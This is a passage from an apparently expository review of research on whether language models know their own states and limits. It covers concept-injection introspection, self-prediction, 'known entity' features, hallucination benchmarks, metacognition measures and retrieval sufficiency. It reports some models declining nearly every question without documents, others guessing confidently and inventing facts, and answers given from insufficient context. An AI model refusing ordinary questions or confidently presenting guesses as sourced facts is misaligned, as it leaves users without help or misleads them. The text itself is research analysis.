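| Chat model without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model reports detecting a planted concept equally often whether or not one is there. In OLMo, a model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training, the ability to tell the difference first appeared when training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Macar and colleagues suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this suppresses correct reports along with false ones. When they trained one small addition to the model's activations, detection of new concepts rose by 75 percentage points with no meaningful increase in false alarms.

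### A signal that the usual answer hides

When a model defaults to answering "no", its answers can show almost no sign of an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed a fixed opening exchange, and stopped before asking about it. The model therefore had to detect the injection from the stored results, since it could not infer it from its own wording or react to an ongoing disturbance.

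They read the probability of "yes" directly from the output instead of counting sampled answers:

| Prompt | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation of the experiment | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a document on how models could access earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document might simply have made the model more willing to say "yes". If it had multiplied the odds of "yes" by the same factor in both columns, the ratio between the columns' odds would have stayed the same. With the rounded figures, that ratio was

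$$\frac{0.003/0.997}{0.002/0.998}\approx 1.5\quad\text{(plain)},\qquad \frac{0.399/0.601}{0.008/0.992}\approx 82\quad\text{(with the document)}$$

The document therefore made the answer much more sensitive to the injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. This looks like a signal inside the model that doesn't reach its answer. The researchers have not shown what causes the drop.

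The late layers also contained information about which concept had been injected. The researchers injected one of nine concepts and had the model choose from a shuffled, numbered list. They measured mutual information, the number of bits by which the choice reduced uncertainty about the injected concept. Nine equally likely concepts have an uncertainty of $\log_2 9\approx 3.17$ bits. The choice removed 0.61 bits under the plain prompt and 1.05 with the document, leaving as much uncertainty as about six and four equally likely concepts, respectively. With the best of 24 prompts, it removed 1.66 bits. Even then, the model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

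Several results make it doubtful that the document taught the model how to introspect. The model reached 84% accuracy (averaged over injection and control trials) when the prompt contained meaningless filler text and asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed particularly salient. With the informative document and the correct explanation, it reached 70%. With the same document, it reached 84% when the researchers falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. A "no" is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to report, since the same prompt can fail to reveal a signal in one model and suppress it in another.

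### Detecting an injection, or just something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the usual experiment cannot show whether a model detects that someone altered its activations or only that its state is unusual, because both are true on every injection trial. They added trials that changed only the text, with an opening such as "You are obsessed with X".

When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could choose only between an injection and no injection, they detected injections with few false alarms, but they also labeled many of the text manipulations as injections. When they were given a third option for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention" for both injections and text manipulations. Gemma 3 27B also failed the three-way test.

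The model's mistakes in the two-way choice are partly understandable, since a text about an obsession with bread also activates the concept of bread and the model had no better option. Its failure in the three-way choice is stronger evidence against the claim that models detect tampering with their activations, but it doesn't prove that they lack introspection. As Singh and colleagues note, a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from.

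Their deeper objection is that accuracy alone can't establish Lindsey's fourth condition. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeded some length could detect many injections without representing the system's own thoughts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim that their model reports interventions, not that it monitors its own thinking.

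### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Privileged access can also be tested without altering the activations, by asking two models to predict what one of them will do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict facts about its own answers, such as their second character, and GPT-4o to predict the same facts about Llama's answers. On new kinds of prompts, Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model.

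The researchers then fine-tuned a self-predicting model to change its behavior without describing the change to it, and its predictions shifted toward the new behavior. This suggests that the model did more than repeat facts from its training. It may internally compute the answer it would give, then identify the requested property of that answer. The advantage was limited to short, simple outputs, and models could not predict properties of long ones such as stories.

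Llama's advantage has another possible explanation. Two models with similar training will tend to agree, and no model is more similar to Llama than Llama itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in 21 open models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, as in "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences,

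$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

The second measure, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, comes from asking the model which sentence is better. If model $A$ has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities more closely than they match model $B$'s, even when $B$ is nearly identical. Some pairs of models differed only in the random seed used in training.

The models judged grammar well by both measures, but a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion rests on null results, which don't prove that there is no advantage. It adds that the knowledge a model uses to judge sentences may be real even if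 it differs from the knowledge it uses to write them.

A model can also seem to detect its own activations when it is only using the input. In some studies, researchers sort a model's activations into categories and test whether the model can learn from examples to predict the category. But these categories can be predicted without access to the activations. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the words of the input, before any processing by the model, did as well as the model or better. In one test with Gemma 3 27B, such a classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%.

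These experiments are compatible with a modest kind of privileged access. A model can predict its short answers using its own learned associations, which an outsider has to learn from examples. The model doesn't need to inspect any particular thought to do this, and comparing it with a near-identical model may not reveal the advantage.

### Planted concepts and pictures

Perception adds a further question, because a model has to separate what it sees from what comes from elsewhere in its processing. Psychologists call this ability reality monitoring. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested it in six vision-language models, in what they believe is the first study of introspection by concept injection in such models. They showed each model an image, sometimes injected a concept, and asked for the main visible object, whether there was an injected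 thought, and what it was. They scaled each injection to the size of the activation it changed:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the concept's direction with length 1, so $\alpha=0.2$ adds a vector 20% as long as the activation.

With a plain gray image, Gemma 3 27B reported 45% of the injections and gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. In 35% of the injection trials, it also named the concept correctly and didn't list it as visible. It was the only model that named the concept clearly more often than it did when a prompt just asked for the first word that came to mind. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the injections but named the exact concept in only 3% of trials.

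Showing Gemma a picture of an object nearly eliminated its correct reports. Their share fell from 35% to 3% with generated pictures of other objects, and from 42% to 2% with real photographs on a smaller set of concepts. To find where in the model this happened, the researchers replaced the picture's activations with those of the gray image at different layers. This restored the correct reports when done by layer 15, but not from layer 25 onward, because information from the picture had already reached the text positions by then.

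The place of the injection also mattered. The researchers made visual directions from the model's activations for pictures of each concept and added them to the vectors that represent the gray image:

| What they added | Strength $\alpha$ | Concept named as visible | Injection reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text direction, while the model answered | 0.2 | 23% | 45% |
| Visual direction, image vectors at layer 21 | 0.2 | 47% | 0% |
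| Visual direction, image vectors at layer 5 | 0.4 | 62% | 0% |
| Visual direction, inside the vision encoder | 1.0 | 43% | 0% |
| Random direction, image vectors at layer 21 | 0.8 | 0% | 46% |

Gemma treated the planted visual concepts as things it saw and never reported them as injections in these settings. The last row shows that it could react to a random disturbance in the image vectors, but that disturbance was also stronger than the planted concepts at that layer, so the comparison doesn't prove that meaning alone made the difference.

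The planted objects also appeared in ordinary descriptions. When the researchers injected a visual concept into Gemma's processing of photographs that didn't contain it, 87% of one-sentence captions mentioned the absent object. In one example, the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. Without an injection, no caption mentioned the object. When asked directly whether the object was there, the model's "yes" answers rose only from 7% to 12–19%, and injecting unrelated or random directions had similar effects.

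False reports also occurred when nothing had been injected. Under one rewording of the prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary concept pictures, giving associations such as "temptation" for an apple. A correct report under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model can generally tell what it sees from what it thinks.

### From a planted concept to a misread digit

A planted concept is easier to detect than most misreadings because it usually has nothing to do with the conversation. If the encoder turns a blurred 8 into something like a sharp 3, the resulting activations look ordinary, so a mechanism that responds to unusual activations would miss the error. The visual injections in Gemma resemble this case because the model received a coherent pattern for an object and reported seeing it.

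Heavy noise in a picture may be closer to the random disturbance, which Gemma often flagged. For such pictures, the objection that a model detects only general oddness matters less to the user, because a warning about an odd state would be useful even without true introspection, as long as odd states were more likely to lead to wrong answers. None of the injection experiments tested this, because they measured whether the model reported the planted concept, not whether it recognized its own visual errors.

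Kim and Moon's study of damaged pictures comes closer to testing privileged access in vision, and even GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no advantage from being the model in question. Researchers could test individual misreadings instead of groups of pictures by adapting Song, Mahowald and Hu's comparison. They would show a model and a near-identical second model the same pictures and the first model's answers, then ask each which answers are wrong. If the first model has access to how well it encoded a particular digit, it should find its own errors more reliably than the second model does.

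## Knowing whether a fact can be recalled

When a model answers a factual question from memory rather than from a picture, useful doubt depends on how well it judges whether its weights contain the fact. Researchers can look up the right answers, so they can compare the model's judgment with whether it answered correctly, across thousands of questions.

### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models to make this judgment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted the right ones, $k$. They then gave the model an extra output that reads only the question and produces a probability $p$ that the model knows the answer. Training minimized

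$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{k}{30}\log p-\Big(1-\frac{k}{30}\Big)\log(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest when $p=k/30$, so if the model gets a question right in 20 of 30 attempts, the ideal prediction is 67%. The model learns to predict its own success rate before writing an answer.

The predictions separated the trivia questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't. They partly carried over to other tasks, such as arithmetic and programming, but were poorly calibrated there. They also rose appropriately when the prompt included a document relevant to the question.

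The models are old, but the result shows that a network can predict, before answering, whether it will recall a fact. Like the probes in earlier experiments, the extra output was trained on many graded answers. It may have learned partly that obscure topics are hard for any model, so its success isn't enough to show privileged access.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no extra output. They showed the model a question with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True". The method worked better when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question.

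### Familiar names and missing facts

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found part of the mechanism in Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector down into a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They asked the model about athletes, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Some features were active mainly on known names in all four categories, and others mainly on unknown ones.

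Steering showed that these features can control whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the chat model declined questions about names it knew. When they strengthened a "known" feature, it invented facts about names it didn't know. They had found the features in the base model, so chat training probably linked refusals to a distinction the base model already represented.

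*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a "can't answer" response are active by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers switched on the suppressing features for the Batkin question, the model answered that he plays chess. The gates in Gemma 3 similarly promote "No" unless something suppresses them.

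The same mechanism can misfire without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

The weakness of these features is that they respond to a name rather than to the particular fact requested. Familiarity with a name is usually a good guide to whether the model can recall the fact, because training texts that mention a person often also contain facts about them. It should be least reliable for obscure facts about well-known people.

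This explanation has experimental support, but only from a few cases in older models. Anthropic's researchers found their tracing method informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Steering experiments show that such features can make a model invent an answer, but they don't measure how many invented answers the features cause in ordinary use.

### Grading "I don't know"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a current benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and many of them ask for obscure facts about identifiable subjects. One example, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". A model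 could easily recognize Redding's name without knowing the year.

The models get no documents or search tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ as the numbers of responses in these four groups,

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

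The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right, and gives the share of them that it answered wrongly.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among 36. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Scores have since risen so much that Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for the harder set, gives enough figures to work out how two leading models responded:

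| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 recalled more facts, but Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers. About 93% of Carbon's fully right or wrong answers were right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 93% right by answering them all, yet no model on the leaderboard has got more than 68% right. Carbon must therefore have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, rather than declining indiscriminately. In this case, the model has a signal of when its recall is unreliable, and its responses reflect that signal in a way that helps the reader.

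A low hallucination rate alone would not have shown this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that the lowest rate on the earlier question set, 1%, was for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Such a model can achieve that rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On the current set, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right.

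Conversely, a model can answer enough questions correctly to earn the top net score despite guessing often. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI report, notes that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for both accuracy and net score but 15th for avoiding wrong answers.

### How different habits can tie

Anthropic reports a near-tie in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). On the benchmark's public questions, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below Mythos 5 and within the margin of error. It declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. (A successor has since appeared, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes.)

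A small example shows how such a tie can arise. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. If it answers, it has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them, a 50% chance on 20 and a 10% chance on the remaining 30. A cautious version answers only the first 50 and a bolder version answers the first 70. A third model knows more but never declines:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
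|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious version | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 9% |
| Bolder version | 55 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 33% |
| Knows more, never declines | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 100% |

The cautious and bolder versions have the same knowledge and can judge it equally well. They tie because the bolder version answers 20 more questions and gets ten right and ten wrong, which cancel out. The third model makes up for its lack of caution by knowing more.

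These models would differ in usefulness to someone for whom a wrong answer does serious harm. If a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, their scores would be 25, −5 and −50. The benchmark weights right and wrong answers equally, which penalizes guessing more than plain accuracy does, but a guess with even odds still does not lower a model's expected score.

The example suggests one explanation for the Mythos results. If Mythos 5.1 differed from Mythos 5 only in answering some questions that Mythos 5 declined, those extra answers must have been right slightly less than half the time. The model would then be answering more often without having become worse at judging its own memory. But its knowledge may have changed too, and the grades alone don't show which explanation is right.

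On the earlier question set, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Fable 5.1, from a different company, scored 43. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and, given its score, got about 24% wrong. Astra's accuracy was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 65%, so it got at most about 65% right and at most about 21% wrong. Astra scored slightly higher despite getting fewer questions right because it gave fewer wrong answers.

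To compare self-knowledge directly, researchers need to know how the models would have answered the questions they declined. They can find out by requiring an answer to every question and recording the model's confidence in each. A model that declines well would have low confidence mainly where its forced answer is wrong. In the example, the cautious version would get only 13 of its 50 declined questions right. If it had declined 50 questions at random, it would have given about 29 right answers and 21 wrong ones, for a net score of 8 instead of 40.

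### Allowing for how hard the task is

Even with a confidence for every answer, models are hard to compare because they also differ in ability. Signal detection theory separates how well a model does the task (first-order performance) from discrimination (second-order sensitivity). AUROC measures discrimination, but it also depends on first-order performance.

The theory's basic case is a choice between two options, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. It assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies from sentence to sentence along a bell curve. Positive sentences have a higher average than negative ones, and the model answers "positive" when the evidence exceeds a cutoff. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

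$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and $F$ is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, the positions are about 1 and −1, so their difference, $d'$, is about 2. A bias toward the label "positive" raises both $H$ and $F$ but in theory leaves $d'$ unchanged.

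An ideal observer is most confident when the evidence is far from the cutoff. With two equally common options and a cutoff midway between the averages, one can calculate what its confidence would achieve:

| $d'$ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | about 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | about 0.80 |

Both observers use all the evidence they have, and neither is better at judging itself. The second has a higher AUROC only because the task is easier for it.

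Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the pattern of confidence that researchers actually observed. Dividing by the real $d'$ gives the efficiency ratio

$$M=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A meta-$d'$/$d'$ ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all the evidence available for its choice. If $d'$ is 2 and meta-$d'$ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, and the model's confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer whose $d'$ is 1.4.

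*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) argues that researchers should use this approach whenever possible. The study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the". After each choice, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale. Each task had 10,000 or 20,000 trials.

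Every ratio was between 0.5 and 1, so the models' stated confidence was informative, but they didn't use all the available evidence. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's $d'$ was more than twice that of the other models, but its advantage in the ratio was too small to be conclusive. Its lead there came mostly from doing the task itself better. On the other two tasks, GPT-5's ratio exceeded DeepSeek's by 0.16 and 0.21.

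In a separate experiment, all three models chose one of the two options less often when the prompt described it as risky to choose wrongly. A model can change its cutoff while its evidence stays the same, as the cautious and bolder versions did in the example above.

### Does the ratio work for free answers?

All three of these tasks offer two options, but most factual questions have no fixed list of answers. Researchers can still use the ratio by treating "right" and "wrong" as if they were the two options. This is meant to correct for ability, which AUROC does not do, and to put recall on the same scale as perception.

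Cacioli (2026) used the ratio for free answers in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but now rejects it. In the sentence task, each trial yields a choice and a separate confidence rating. In free answering, the model always writes an answer and never chooses between "right" and "wrong", so there is no first-order choice from which to calculate $d'$. Researchers who calculate it anyway have to take both $d'$ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, which keeps the ratio near 1 whatever the model's self-knowledge.

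In Cacioli's data, the remaining differences in the ratio almost perfectly followed the spread of confidence among wrong answers relative to right ones (a rank correlation of 0.95). The ratio was measuring the shape of the two confidence distributions, not how efficiently the model judged itself.

The study replaces it with a measure from information theory:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

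The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. Cacioli applied it to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as confidence. These are the results for 5,000 trivia questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of uncertainty removed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
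| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

When Cacioli kept only the most confident half of the answers, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for the base version of Llama and by 17 for Gemma. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions in all four models, so an average over all subjects can hide a weakness in one subject.

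Cacioli's objection is convincing for free answers, and Servajean and Servajean don't contradict it, since they describe meta-d′ as a method for binary tasks. But the problem they raise remains, because the new measure corrects for the number of right answers, not for how hard the errors are to detect. Even that correction is tiny here, since the uncertainty is 0.999 bits at 47.8% accuracy and 0.953 bits at 62.7%. The new measure ranks the models exactly as AUROC does. Gemma's low score could mean that it judges itself poorly, or that a more accurate model's errors are near misses that would be hard for any model to detect.

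Researchers could keep the ratio by showing the model a question with a proposed answer that is right half the time, then asking it to judge the answer true or false and say how sure it is. This resembles the "True" test that Kadavath and colleagues used, and it would give a valid $d'$. But it would measure whether a model recognizes a right answer, which can be easier than recalling one.

Accurate grading may matter more than the choice of measure. In earlier versions of Cacioli's paper, an automated scorer rejected many right answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers. Correcting the grading raised Mistral's measured accuracy by 13 percentage points and moved its confidence from most informative of the four models to third. The earlier finding that less accurate models have more informative confidence weakened on one set of questions and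 disappeared on the other. When a grader marks a confident right answer as wrong, the model appears less knowledgeable and less aware of its limits.

### Recognizing an object and recalling a fact about it

Questions about pictures often combine perception with recall. Ding and colleagues found that stated confidence was less reliable on such questions than token probability or agreement among repeated answers. They also compared their three vision-language models with text-only language models. Processing a picture together with the question lowered both accuracy and confidence, but confidence matched accuracy more closely.

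That improvement could come from a general drop in confidence rather than better self-knowledge. On hard questions, where most answers are wrong, the measure gives a high score for marking every answer "unsure", even if the model can't identify its errors.

Suppose again that a user asks who designed the building in a photograph. If a wrong identification never leads to the right architect, then

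$$P(\text{right})=P(\text{building recognized})\times P(\text{architect recalled}\mid\text{building recognized})$$

A model with a 95% chance of recognizing the building and a 50% chance of recalling its architect will name the architect correctly 47.5% of the time. So will a model with those two chances reversed. Both would be well calibrated if they stated 47.5% confidence, but the first model's user should look up the architect, while the second model's user should take a better photograph.

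Researchers can separate the steps by asking the model to name the building in the photograph and then, in a new conversation without the photograph, asking who designed the building with that name:

| Names the building in the photograph | Knows the architect when given the name | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Recognition |
| Yes | No | Recall |
| No | No | Both |
| Yes | Yes | Neither alone; if the combined question still fails, the model did not connect the steps |

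The known-entity mechanism could make recognition errors especially hard to detect. If a model mistakes an obscure town hall for a famous one, the features for familiar names would respond to the famous building. The model would then easily recall an architect, and it could assign that name a high probability because the architect did design the famous building. This assumes that the mechanism works for pictures as it does for written names, which the experiments on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not test.

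In such a case, confidence in the recalled fact is justified, but the identification of the building is in doubt. If the model were asked to name the building and give a separate confidence in that name, the user could check the identification. Xuan and colleagues tried a two-step prompt that collects confidence in this way, by having a model rate its description of a picture before answering.

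## Judging whether supplied documents contain the answer

A model that can't recall who designed a building may still answer correctly if a search system gives it a page with the architect's name. Knowing when to doubt an answer then depends on judging whether the text in the model's context contains the fact the user asked for, rather than whether the model remembers it.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

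In a basic retrieval-augmented system, software cuts a collection of documents into passages, and an encoder turns each passage into a vector. The encoder does the same with the user's question. The system then puts the question and the few passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's into the model's context, and the model writes an answer. A search agent is a model that can repeat this process, reading the results, writing new queries and deciding when to stop.

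Retrieval can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different admission:

- The search misses a document that has the answer. The model should report that its search found nothing and leave open that the answer exists elsewhere.
- The document lacks the answer. The model should name the missing fact, so that the user stops looking there.
- The model overlooks an answer that is in its context. It can't admit an oversight it hasn't noticed, so the most it can accurately report is that it found no answer and which parts it checked.

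When the supplied passages lack the answer, a model may not be able to tell from them whether the search missed a document that has it or no such document exists. It also needs information about what the search covered. Even a record of the pages found may not be enough. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) points out that an agent sees only what the search software returns, so the software can find a useful passage and drop it before the agent reads it.

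### The right person without the date

Passages close to the answer are especially risky. *NOVA* (2026), a study of stated confidence in retrieval systems, sorts passages by whether they support the right answer, support a wrong one, are on topic but insufficient, or are irrelevant.

Suppose a user asks in what year a museum appointed its first director. The search returns an on-topic but insufficient sentence: "Maria Keller, the museum's first director, opened the new wing in 1974." The model could reply in three ways:

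| Reply | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|
| "1974." | Repeat a date that looks sourced but belongs to a different event |
| "I can't answer that." | Start again, without knowing what the search found |
| "The passage identifies Maria Keller as the first director and shows her opening a wing in 1974, but it doesn't give the year of her appointment." | Search for Keller's appointment, probably in or before 1974 |

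A benchmark that sorts replies into right, wrong and declined would give the second and third replies the same mark. It would even count the guess as right if the museum happened to appoint Keller in 1974, although nothing in the passage supports that.

### When a context is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines what the museum passage lacks. A context is sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question "Which country does Ali live in?" because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a page with a wrong date can still be sufficient, and a system can apply the label without knowing the right answer.

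Joren and colleagues labeled contexts automatically by having Gemini 1.5 Pro list the smaller questions that lead to the answer, answer each from the text, and then judge whether the text contained enough to answer the main question. With one worked example in the prompt, its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

The human labels also show how models behave in each condition. These are the numbers of replies, worked out from the published percentages:

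| Model | Sufficient context (63): right | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient context (52): right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 2 | 16 | 5 | 29 | 18 |

All four models declined much more often when the context was insufficient, so they could detect the difference to some degree. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did answer from an insufficient context, it was right only five times in 24. Newer models have long since replaced these four and may do better.

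Results differed on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two larger sets of questions that often require facts from several pages. With insufficient context, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, but they also gave many right answers. GPT-4o got about 60% right on both sets. A model can get such questions right by remembering the fact, guessing on a yes-or-no question or filling a small gap in the text. Even when the answer is right, a user who believes it came from the documents is mistaken about its source.

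### Why extra text can make a model less willing to decline

Joren and colleagues found that models were less likely to decline to answer when they received documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of declining fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. The researchers suggest that any added text makes a model more confident, even text that doesn't contain the answer.

Some of this drop is desirable, since a model should decline less often once it has the answer. Gemini's figure of 100% without documents matches its result on FreshQA, a set of questions about recent facts. If the other figures also come from that set, the documents were sufficient for 77% of the questions, and a model that declined only when they were insufficient would have declined the other 23%.

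The rate of wrong answers is more informative. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma answered 10% of questions wrongly without documents and 66% wrongly with insufficient ones. The 66% covers only questions whose documents were insufficient, and those questions may be harder, which could explain part of the increase. When the small model Mistral 7B was tested on the same MuSiQue questions with and without documents, the documents reduced how often it declined to answer from 30% to 12%, but its wrong answers also fell slightly, from 64% to 59%. The risk therefore seems to come from insufficient documents in particular, which an average over all questions can hide.

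The mechanism is unknown. When a model answers from memory, a familiar name can suppress its default refusal. A passage about Maria Keller might have a similar effect by making her name familiar. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same features activate in both cases.

Training Mistral on examples of "I don't know" did not make it decline more questions. Joren and colleagues took 2,000 HotpotQA questions with documents and replaced the answers to 400 of them, all with insufficient context, with "I don't know". After training, the model declined only 2% of questions, down from 9%, and its wrong answers rose from 44% to 57%. The training data may have contributed to this result. Only about 44% of contexts in that part of HotpotQA were sufficient, so roughly 1,120 of the 2,000 were not. With 400 relabeled, about 720 examples would still have trained the model to give a definite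 answer from insufficient text.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

The simplest way to use the label is to decline to answer whenever the context is insufficient, but on HotpotQA this would discard many right answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 67.5% of questions right with sufficient context and 49.4% with insufficient context. If 44% of contexts are sufficient, the rule would keep right answers to about 30% of all questions and discard right answers to another 28%.

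Joren and colleagues instead combined the label with the model's confidence in a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{wrong})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_1c+\beta_2s)$$

Here $c$ is the confidence, $s$ is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, and the weights $\beta$ come from graded examples. The system declines to answer when the estimated risk is too high. It can therefore accept an answer from an insufficient context if the model is very confident, and reject one from a sufficient context if the model is unsure.

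Combining the label with confidence made the accepted answers more accurate than using confidence alone, at the same share of questions answered. On HotpotQA, the gain was more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions, and more than 10% for Gemma when it answered only the safest ones. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got 18% right overall, the fitted weight on the label was zero and there was no gain.

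The sufficiency label helps because it adds information that the model's confidence doesn't fully reflect. A separate model produced the label from only the question and the documents, so this is another outside check that doesn't depend on the answering model's self-knowledge. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) checks even earlier, estimating whether at least one retrieved passage is trustworthy before the model writes anything.

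### Finding what someone removed

Declining for the right reason requires noticing that something is absent. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested a simple version of this ability. They gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. They scored the answers by

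$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of missing lines the model listed, $FP$ the number of lines it listed that weren't missing, and $FN$ the number of missing lines it left out.

The best model at finding removed lines, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and no model scored above 40% on code changes. Inserted lines were much easier to find. When Fu and colleagues added sentences from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

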